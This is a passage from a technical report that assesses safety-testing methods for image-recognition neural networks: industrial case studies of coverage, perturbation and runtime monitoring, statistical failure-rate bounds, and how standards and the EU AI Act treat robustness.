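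The retina team's results were much weaker. The monitor flagged 27 of 3,483 images because their patterns were new to it. The network misclassified 784 images, and only nine of those were among the 27, so the monitor missed almost 99% of the errors. One third of the flagged images were misclassified, compared with 22.5% of all images. A random selection of 27 images would contain about six errors on average, and nine or more about 13% of the time, so the warnings may have been no better than chance.

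One likely reason is that few neurons changed state. If most of a layer is fixed, only a few patterns can occur, and thousands of training images will probably produce nearly all of them. Another likely reason is the kind of error. An image of a retina with one faint spot is much like an image of a healthy retina, for the network as well as for a person, so it need not produce a new pattern.

The team also used the stored patterns to show the examiner the training images whose patterns most closely match the patient's, along with experts' diagnoses of those images. A doctor can then judge whether the comparison is reasonable, but the feature could also make a wrong answer more convincing. If the network classifies a diseased retina as healthy, the images it treats as similar will often be healthy, so the examiner will see several reassuring examples. Since 775 of the 784 errors had familiar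 patterns, this could happen often. fortiss presents the feature as a source of trust but reports no trial with doctors to show whether it helps them catch mistakes.

Later monitors are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) shows why such a check is necessary. A network that had learned only digits was given 10,000 pictures of clothes, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with more than 95% confidence. The paper also describes newer versions of the pattern monitor that use graphics processors instead of decision diagrams, or that group the training activations into clusters and record a range for each cluster. The method in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combines each neuron's output with its influence on the decision, and it outperformed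 21 earlier methods on three image benchmarks.

These advances address unfamiliar inputs, but most of the retina errors seem to have occurred on familiar ones. Cheng and colleagues also point out that there is still no rigorous way to design and validate such monitors. They count their own test among the bad examples because its only unfamiliar pictures were of clothes.

### Tunnel cameras

The tunnel team measured neuron pair coverage of 25.39% on a set of 40 images and 25.58% on a set of 509.

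Both figures are close to 25%, the lowest possible value. By the same reasoning as for the retina network, about 0.8% of the neurons switched between on and off over the 40 images and about 1.2% over the 509. One would expect more neurons to switch, since vehicles come and go, even though fixed cameras show much the same scene all day. The threshold for counting a neuron as on may have been poorly suited to the chosen layer.

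Whatever the cause, the figures were of little use to the team. Using nearly thirteen times as many images raised coverage by only 0.19 percentage points, which could mean that the additional images were repetitive or that most of the missing combinations were impossible. If the retina team's reasoning applied here, the tunnel network would be an even better candidate for pruning. A tester who treats coverage as a target would instead collect more images. Because low coverage can be used to justify either decision, a team needs other evidence to choose between them.

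The perturbation test revealed a clearer problem. Noise caused an average loss of 95%, so the network recognised hardly anything in the noisy images. After the team retrained it with noise in the training data, the average loss was still between 92% and 94.5%, depending on the test. This improvement was too small to matter in a tunnel. Either the retraining was ineffective or the noise was too strong for any network to handle. Testing at several noise levels, including the level the cameras actually produce, would have shown which.

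Training on altered images can work much better than it did in the tunnel project. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that such training, combined with continued learning, significantly improved driving assistance systems in unfamiliar environments. The two results do not contradict each other, because that study measured driving performance rather than loss of confidence. Still, the tunnel result is no reason to give up on the technique.

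ISSD's new system nevertheless did well in its final comparison. It found all 97 stationary vehicles in a test video, while the old system found 78. This difference is far too large to be chance if the cases are independent, but vehicles in one video share the same cameras and lighting. The perfect result also doesn't show that the new system will never miss a vehicle, since its true miss rate could be as high as 3% even if the cases were independent.

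fortiss' *Case study Smart Tunnel* adds that false alarms fell by around 50%, that detection became faster and that hardware cost less per video stream. It gives no counts for the false alarms. It also describes the new system as "maintaining complete event capture", which would suggest that the old one had already caught everything, but in the test video the old system missed a fifth of the stationary vehicles. The two statements may refer to different tests.

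None of this isolates the effect of the toolkit. The new system uses deep learning instead of conventional image processing, ISSD also changed the hardware, and fortiss coached its engineers. The switch to deep learning could account for the whole improvement. The loss under noise, the only toolkit measurement with before and after values, barely changed.

### What an uncontrolled report can show

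Neither project had a control team that built the same network with the same help but without the kit, so the reports cannot establish that the kit caused an improvement or that another team should expect one. A single example can still establish that something is possible. The retina project shows that a small company could run the kit's measurements on a realistic network and that a network could shrink by 74% with almost no loss of accuracy.

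The teams followed recommendations based on the kit's metrics and then reported better values of those same metrics. This shows that developers can improve a metric when they try to, but not that the product fails less often. Accuracy on new patients or the number of incidents missed over a year would be better outcomes to measure. Pfeifer describes the retina system as a prototype for testing feasibility and says that the project did not analyse the regulatory requirements. fortiss' *Medical technology* (2021) reports that Ubotica was working with camera manufacturers and the Irish public health service to bring the system to market, but this was a plan rather than a clinical result.

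fortiss made the toolkit, and the companies had an interest in presenting successful projects. Failed projects are also less likely to appear on a website at all. The unflattering details are therefore among the more credible ones. A team that wanted only to advertise would have had little reason to publish a coverage of 25.58%, a loss that stayed above 90% or a monitor that caught nine errors out of 784.

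Cheng and colleagues give no figures for their claim about Audi, so it has less support than the claims about either project. In the abstract of the toolkit paper, they write that a proprietary version helped "to improve the quality" of Audi's highway component, but in the main text they write that it helped "to understand the quality". The second claim is more modest and safer to rely on. Audi also helped to fund the work, so it was not an independent judge. The 2018 paper on the runtime monitor mentions a similar trial on a highway system that selects the vehicle ahead, again without results. The kit's web page, fortiss' *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks*, also lists space navigation as a use, but without figures.

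### Industrial tests with a comparison

Other industrial projects have tested networks with perturbations and published more informative comparisons, though with different tools. *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes two trials of the institute's testing program, AIMOS. For Renault, AIMOS ranked several networks that inspect photographs of axle welds by how stable their answers remained as the photographs became blurrier. For Airbus, it tested 45 networks that choose avoidance manoeuvres for aircraft, checking whether they chose the mirror-image manoeuvre when another aircraft approached from the mirror-image angle. Forty-two were more than 95% stable, and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

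This test is easy to run because it needs no correct answers, and comparing 45 networks immediately shows which three need attention. But a network that turns towards the other aircraft from both sides would pass it perfectly. CEA-List is reporting on its own program, as fortiss did.

*Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* compares how an industrial detector and reference models perform on altered images. The tunnel project could have used such a comparison. If well-known networks had also lost 95% of their confidence, the noise was probably too strong, and if they had lost 20%, the problem was in the tunnel network.

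The most detailed recent report, *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026), covers tests of three networks that find screws for a laptop-refurbishing robot at the Danish Technological Institute. A wrong detection could make the robot damage a laptop. The testing program, PROBE, adds a faint coloured spot with soft edges to an image and varies the spot's position, size and colour. A search algorithm keeps the spots that lower the network's confidence or shift its outline of the screw, preferring small and faint ones. Each run tries 20,000 spots per image and ends with 40.

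The researchers gave random search the same budget of 20,000 spots. The table shows the share of the resulting images on which each network made an error. Most of the test images came from the networks' own training data, but 25 were new.

| Network's training images | PROBE, training images | Random, training images | PROBE, new images | Random, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
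| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

PROBE found more errors in every case, and on the training images it did so with fainter or smaller spots. Both methods had the same budget, so the advantage must come from the search. Neither fortiss project could support that conclusion for its own tool. However, random search is a weak baseline, and another guided search would have been a harder test.

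Testing on training data seems to make networks look more robust than they are. PROBE's error rates were about one and a half times as high on the new images, though the exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 25 of them. The third network was the most robust on both sets of images, although it had the fewest training images. Its training included fixtures, cropping and rotation, and the study did not separate their effects.

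Even when a spot caused no error, it could lower the network's confidence. Confidence changed by more than 0.05 in 17.8% of these cases for the first network, compared with about 1% for the third. An engineer could use such changes to find images that the network is close to getting wrong.

Because PROBE searches for image changes that cause errors, its percentages do not estimate how often real scratches and reflections will make the robot miss a screw. Isaku and colleagues suggest adding the images that caused errors to the training data, but they did not retrain the networks or count damaged laptops.

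## From test results to safety requirements

Coverage figures and robustness scores become safety evidence only when an argument connects them to a claim about the product. The Goal Structuring Notation diagram in nn-dependability-kit outlines such an argument.

### From the top goal to the evidence

Under the top goal, that the network functions correctly, Cheng and colleagues set separate goals for each phase of development.

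| Phase | Goals | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Labels are correct; the data cover all operating scenarios | t-way coverage and proposed scenarios; nothing specific for labels | Scenarios without images; unlisted conditions |
| Training and validation | The network is right often enough; engineers understand its decisions | Accuracy by scenario; interpretation precision; occlusion sensitivity | How often is enough |
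| Testing and generalization | Answers survive known perturbations; behaviour obeys stated rules | Perturbation loss; formal verification | Unknown perturbations; the largest acceptable loss |
| Operation | The system warns about decisions that the training data do not support | Runtime monitor | What happens after a warning |

The top goal is too strong for any real network, because a single wrong answer refutes it. The retina network gave 784 wrong answers on 3,483 images. A more realistic goal would limit how often a specific kind of error may occur. The diagram also has no rule for combining its branches. A team with 100% pair coverage, 97% accuracy and an average perturbation loss of 5% would still have no way to turn these numbers into a verdict.

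The widest gap is in data preparation, between "all pairs covered" and "all operating scenarios covered". In the A9 example, 48 of the 72 scenarios remain after excluding sunny nights and rain on a dry road. Nine photographs can cover every permitted pair and leave 39 scenarios without an image. Cheng and colleagues describe what coverage provides as "a relative form of completeness", which is accurate but weaker than their goal. To conclude from full pair coverage that the network works in every scenario, a team would also have to show that:

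- the list contains every condition that affects the network;
- the labels are correct;
- the network is right often enough on each pair, which takes many images per pair;
- no failure depends on three or more conditions together.

The last point, the few-factors premise, is still an assumption for neural networks. The simplest fix is to narrow the goal to "the data contain every permitted pair of values of the listed conditions" and make each of the four points a separate goal with its own evidence.

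Accuracy by scenario and t-way coverage, two branches of the diagram, also share a weakness because they use the same list of conditions. If the team left low sun off that list, both measurements can look excellent despite the omission. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. A list that a second team draws up from accident reports would be a better check.

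In the operation branch, a warning reduces risk only if it leads to a useful response. Aravantinos and Schlicht describe three tasks for a safety mechanism: listing the possible faults, detecting them, and reacting to each one. ISO 26262 calls the share of faults that a mechanism detects its "diagnostic coverage". The retina monitor flagged nine of the 784 errors, a diagnostic coverage of about 1%. Reacting can be easy for a retinal camera, which can refer the image to a doctor. It is harder for a self-driving car. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that a car on a highway cannot pause its perception until the images look familiar again.

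### From a hazard to a threshold

Safety engineers identify the hazards of the whole system, derive safety goals, assign each goal a level of rigour, and design an architecture that meets the goals. They know what they need from a neural network only after these steps. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that these requirements must be specific. "Misses an object" is too vague, because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may have different consequences. An error of five degrees in a vehicle's direction may be tolerable where ten degrees is not. They also note that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous quantity such as perturbation loss is useful only once someone has set a limit for it.

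The following example shows the whole chain for an emergency braking system. The figures are invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Operational design domain | City streets, up to 50 km/h, day and night, visibility of at least 100 metres |
| Operating conditions | Light, rain, road surface, clothing, distance |
| Perturbation and severity | Fog with a density of 0.03 per metre |
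| Threshold | At most one missed pedestrian in 10,000, in every combination of light and rain |
| Action on failure | Before release: retrain, or narrow the domain. On the road: slow down |

The severity of a test should follow from the operational design domain, because a generic setting such as "severity level 3" has no connection to the product. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. In the Koschmieder model, fog of density β reduces contrast at distance d to a fraction e<sup>−βd</sup> of its original value, so a visibility of 100 metres corresponds to a β of about 0.03 per metre. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 33 metres to stop. At that distance, a pedestrian keeps 37% of the original contrast. The test should therefore include pedestrians at 33 metres in fog of this density.

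If the network fails, the team can use the same calculation to look for a remedy. At a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 33 metres away keeps only 14% of the original contrast. If the car slows to 30 km/h, it can stop within about 15 metres, and a pedestrian at that distance keeps 40%. Limiting the speed in fog may therefore achieve more than another round of training.

The threshold comes from the risk the team can accept. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the team accepts one failure to brake in 10 million hours. The system may then miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the car also has a radar that misses one pedestrian in 100, the camera network may also miss one in 100, but only if the two fail independently. They don't when, for example, a parked van hides the pedestrian from both.

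Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same connection for trains, where the number of people expected on the tracks determines the share that the system must detect. In Wiesbrock's example of why a threshold should apply to each group separately, a system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets a limit of that size even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. An average over all weather can also hide a dangerous weakness on wet nights.

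### A rule that a solver can check

The kit's cruise control example has a much simpler requirement. The network chooses a vehicle to follow from ten input slots, and it must never choose an empty slot.

In the published example, slots nine and ten are empty, and the solver looks for an input that would make the network choose either one. If the network chooses slot nine, that slot's score is at least as high as every other score, which can be written as a set of linear inequalities.

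The published check covers only situations in which slots nine and ten are empty. A developer could cover all situations with ten checks, one for each slot. In each check, that slot is empty, the other inputs may take any value in their ranges, and the forbidden output is the one that selects the empty slot. If all ten proofs succeed, the rule holds for any number of vehicles. If one fails, the counterexample may contain an arrangement of vehicles that could never occur, in which case the developer would have to add constraints and try again.

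*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) calls this a Boolean guarantee, because the result is either confirmation that the property holds or a counterexample. The survey distinguishes it from a statistical guarantee, which only bounds the error. A Boolean guarantee fits a safety case well because it involves no sampling and the threshold is zero.

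But the proof covers only a small part of the hazard. The network could still follow a real vehicle in the wrong lane. If the module that detects vehicles missed a motorcycle, the motorcycle's slot would appear empty, and the rule would prevent the network from choosing it. A few lines of ordinary code could also enforce the rule without a proof, by discarding the scores of empty slots before the system picks the highest.

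The rule is provable because "empty" can be defined exactly in terms of the network's inputs. "Pedestrian" has no such definition in terms of pixels, so a developer cannot write "never miss a pedestrian" as linear constraints. Goldman and Tsotsos similarly argue that proving an image network works on every image it may receive would require a specification of all those images. Developers therefore have to support most perception requirements with statistics.

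### Why coverage gives no failure rate

Safety standards have traditionally not required a failure rate for software. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that software faults are reproducible, so engineers have no excuse for leaving a known one in place, and measuring how often it occurs makes little sense. Standards instead prescribe good working methods, such as reaching a given level of code coverage. Engineers do estimate failure rates for hardware, because its parts fail unpredictably.

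A neural network is software, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that its failures resemble those of hardware. If a pedestrian moves slightly in the image, the network's output may change for reasons no engineer can foresee. It therefore makes sense to ask how often a network fails.

Suppose a network fails with probability p on each test. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

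(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails less than about 0.3% of the time. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The bound applies only to the version of the network that the team tested, so the count starts again after retraining.

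Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission allows at its four safety integrity levels, with separate limits for equipment in occasional use and equipment in continuous operation. The table also shows how much failure-free testing the 3/n rule would require.

| Level | Highest failure rate per use | Failure-free uses | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours |
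|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years. No team can drive that long before release, so the strictest levels need redundancy and other arguments in addition to tests. These limits apply to a complete safety function, not to each image. A car processes about 108,000 images an hour at 30 images a second, but one misread image rarely causes an accident because the next one usually corrects it.

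The 3/n rule requires tests drawn at random from real operation. A test set built for coverage instead gives rare combinations of conditions far more weight than they have on the road. Suppose a network fails on 5% of wet nights and 0.1% of everything else, and wet nights make up 2% of driving. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. If a quarter of the test images show wet nights, as they might in a set balanced over time of day and road surface, the measured rate is 1.3%. Now suppose a second network has the same weakness on dry days instead, which make up 70% of driving and a quarter of the tests. Its measured rate is also 1.3%, but its true rate is 3.5%, so the test result alone cannot distinguish the two networks.

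Coverage sets can also be very small. Even if the nine A9 photographs were a random sample, nine correct answers would only show that the failure rate is below about 28%. Huang and colleagues write that high coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs, but this doesn't quantify the chance, and for neuron coverage the correlation studies give little support even to this weaker claim.

### Modelling how often each scenario occurs

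Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational design domain together with the probability of everything in it. The description starts from an ontology, a structured list of the objects and conditions that can occur, with their properties and relations. An ontology divides all possible situations into classes, much as a list of operating conditions divides them into scenarios. Wiesbrock's "probabilistically extended ontology" also records how often each class occurs, so a program can draw random test cases in the same proportions.

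A realistic domain has too many combinations of conditions for engineers to assign a probability to each one. Instead, they specify how often each value occurs overall, such as how often it rains, and use simple functions to describe how one condition depends on another. Algorithms then calculate the remaining probabilities and produce a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of each choice depend on earlier choices.

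The worked example is automatic train operation. The program first chooses a type of line, such as regional or high-speed. It then chooses the number of track sections and gives each one a length, a curvature and a direction. Regional lines get more bends than high-speed lines. Signals have a type, a state and a position beside the track. For each choice, the program picks a class, such as "very curved", and then an exact value within it.

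An ontology can always be more detailed, so engineers need to know when to stop. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing a class until the network is equally likely to fail on any test from it. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. In earlier experiments, he reports, rough models gave much better results than combinatorial selection. One of these experiments used a simple example, so the size of the advantage in a real railway or car remains uncertain.

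The model also gives the team a point at which to stop testing. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the team expects. The required number of tests is:

n ≥ (z<sub>1−α</sub>√(p(1 − p)) + z<sub>1−β</sub>√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a network that is as good as expected, β is the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is right at the limit, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With p₀ = 0.001, p = 0.0005 and a 5% chance of each mistake, the team needs about 31,500 tests. A network as good as expected would fail about 16 of them.

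The 3/n rule would require only 3,000 tests for the same limit, but it allows no failures. A network that fails half as often as the limit permits would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000. The longer test is therefore less likely to reject a good network. Wiesbrock also gives a simpler formula, based on a confidence interval around the measured failure rate. The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because the interval then has zero width. The 3/n rule is the right one in that case.

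A team can re-weight existing test results to match the mix of inputs expected in use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have calculated this by weighting their cat and dog results in that ratio.

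Re-weighting reduces precision, because a small number of images carry much of the weight. The first tester's 100 dogs would count for three sevenths of the result. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of 1,000 animals. The 1,000 images would give about the same precision as a random sample of 340. The loss is greater for a covering array, which may contain only one or two images of a common scenario.

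The result's accuracy also depends on the assumed probabilities. In the earlier example of a network that is weak on wet nights, the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3% if wet nights make up 4% of driving instead of 2%. Teams can check such figures against weather records and traffic counts, and should repeat the calculation with less favourable ones. Wiesbrock recommends generating test cases by simulation because labelling enough real ones is laborious. A failure rate measured on simulated images then depends partly on the simulator.

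Wiesbrock considers the results of combinatorial tests invalid without information about how often situations occur. This is right if the tester wants a failure rate, but the tester can find weaknesses without that information. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about 20 wet nights, and perhaps none with a bend and a pedestrian. A team can use a covering array to look for weaknesses in such rare situations and a separate random sample to estimate how often the network fails.

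A team with a probability model can also combine the two approaches by adding up the probabilities of the scenarios in its data. Thirty of 72 scenarios might account for 95% of driving or only 20%, but plain coverage is the same in both cases.

### Can image data sets support a failure rate?

Goldman and Tsotsos think that in most domains developers cannot collect a random sample of everything a camera might see. Most image collections come from photographers and web searches, which do not select images at random. A collector may prefer sunny days, clear views or popular websites, and adding more images from the same sources does not remove this bias. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

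Their mathematical argument uses a formula from survey statistics for the average squared error of a measured accuracy:

error² = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of images the network could ever receive, and n is the number in the test set. The variance σ² is at most 1/4. The correlation ρ measures how strongly an image's presence in the test set is associated with a correct answer on it. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and the error shrinks as n grows, but the error may not shrink if the selection is biased.

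In their example, ρ² is 0.01 and the test set contains half of all possible images. The error is then up to five percentage points, which is no better than for a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that confidence of coming within five points would require testing at least half of all possible images, or 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> if there are 10<sup>20</sup>.

This conclusion does not follow, because it assumes that ρ² would still be 0.01 in a much smaller test set. The paper gives an upper limit on ρ² of n/(N − n). For a billion images out of 10<sup>20</sup>, ρ² cannot exceed 10<sup>−11</sup>, so the value in the example is impossible. The general point is still correct, because when ρ² is at its limit, the error can be as large as σ for any number of images. A team that knows nothing about how its images were selected therefore cannot calculate a useful bound.

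The best reply to this argument is that teams usually know something about how the test images were selected. Suppose a network fails on one in 1,000 images, and the images it gets right are twice as likely to enter the test set as those it gets wrong. The measured failure rate would be about one in 2,000, however many images exist. If the measured rate is a tenth of the maximum allowed, the safety claim could still hold with a selection bias of up to a factor of ten. But such a limit on the bias is hard to justify, and there is no limit for a condition with no images at all, such as snow in a data set from California.

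Random samples are also possible in some settings. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of every X-ray one hospital takes in a year, which can represent the next year's X-rays there if little changes. A carmaker could similarly record randomly chosen moments from a test fleet's journeys. The sample would represent that fleet's roads and drivers, but the carmaker would need further evidence for other countries or a new camera.

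Wiesbrock's re-weighting is another possible answer, but Goldman and Tsotsos object to this kind of correction. Re-weighting works only if reliable outside figures show how common each kind of image is, and if the images within each class are close to a random sample. No such figures exist for images in general, but weather services and road authorities record rain, darkness and traffic, so a team can correct for the conditions it has listed. If a photographer avoided cluttered streets and nobody labelled clutter, re-weighting cannot correct that bias.

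Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. The kit's interpretation precision is a simple way to do this. It can expose a network that recognises ships by the water around them, but it gives no failure rate either. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to products whose failure rate must be shown to be below a threshold, which includes most of the products the kit was designed for.

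### What standards and law require

The main standards documents give developers a process to follow but mostly leave them to set the missing thresholds.

| Document | Subject | Metrics and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in vehicle electronics | Names code coverage measures, but none for data coverage or perturbations |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, for instance from the limits of a sensor or algorithm | The developer sets the acceptance criteria |
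| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including its data | The developer derives them from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Describes types of method, without a general pass mark |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The developer chooses and justifies them |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Requires an "appropriate level"; the developer declares the accuracy metrics |
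| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | The applicant proposes and justifies them |

None of these documents appears to set a minimum t-way coverage or robustness score. That is reasonable, because a retinal camera and a braking system have different hazards. Aravantinos and Schlicht also thought a standard was unlikely to list the typical faults of neural networks soon, as ISO 26262 does for hardware, because developers still use networks for such varied tasks. But a developer who chooses both the metric and the threshold can choose a combination that the network already satisfies. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer chose them before or after seeing the results.

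The AI Act's main provision on robustness is similarly open. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article specifies no perturbation, severity level or minimum score, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

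*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, interprets both terms as resilience against disruptions to performance. Perturbation tests fit this reading well because they measure such disruptions directly. Coverage fits less directly because it describes the tests rather than the system's performance.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only after a significant change in design.

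The dates affect the kit's three applications differently:

- **Cruise control.** Article 15 will not apply directly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows motor vehicles in Section B, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that only a few other provisions of the Act cover products in that section. Vehicle law would have to impose the detailed requirements.
- **Retinal camera.** Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 will probably apply from August 2028 if the device needs an outside assessment. The Commission may limit the duty where medical device law already gives equal protection.
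- **Tunnel monitoring.** Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic, so the date is probably December 2027.

Aviation shows how a regulator can turn the Act's general terms into rules for one industry. According to NASA, the first machine learning guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already addressed whether data sets are complete and representative. T-way coverage concerns completeness, but showing that data are representative requires information about frequency, as in Wiesbrock's model.

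In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. The newest version of EASA's more detailed guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described its approach to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.
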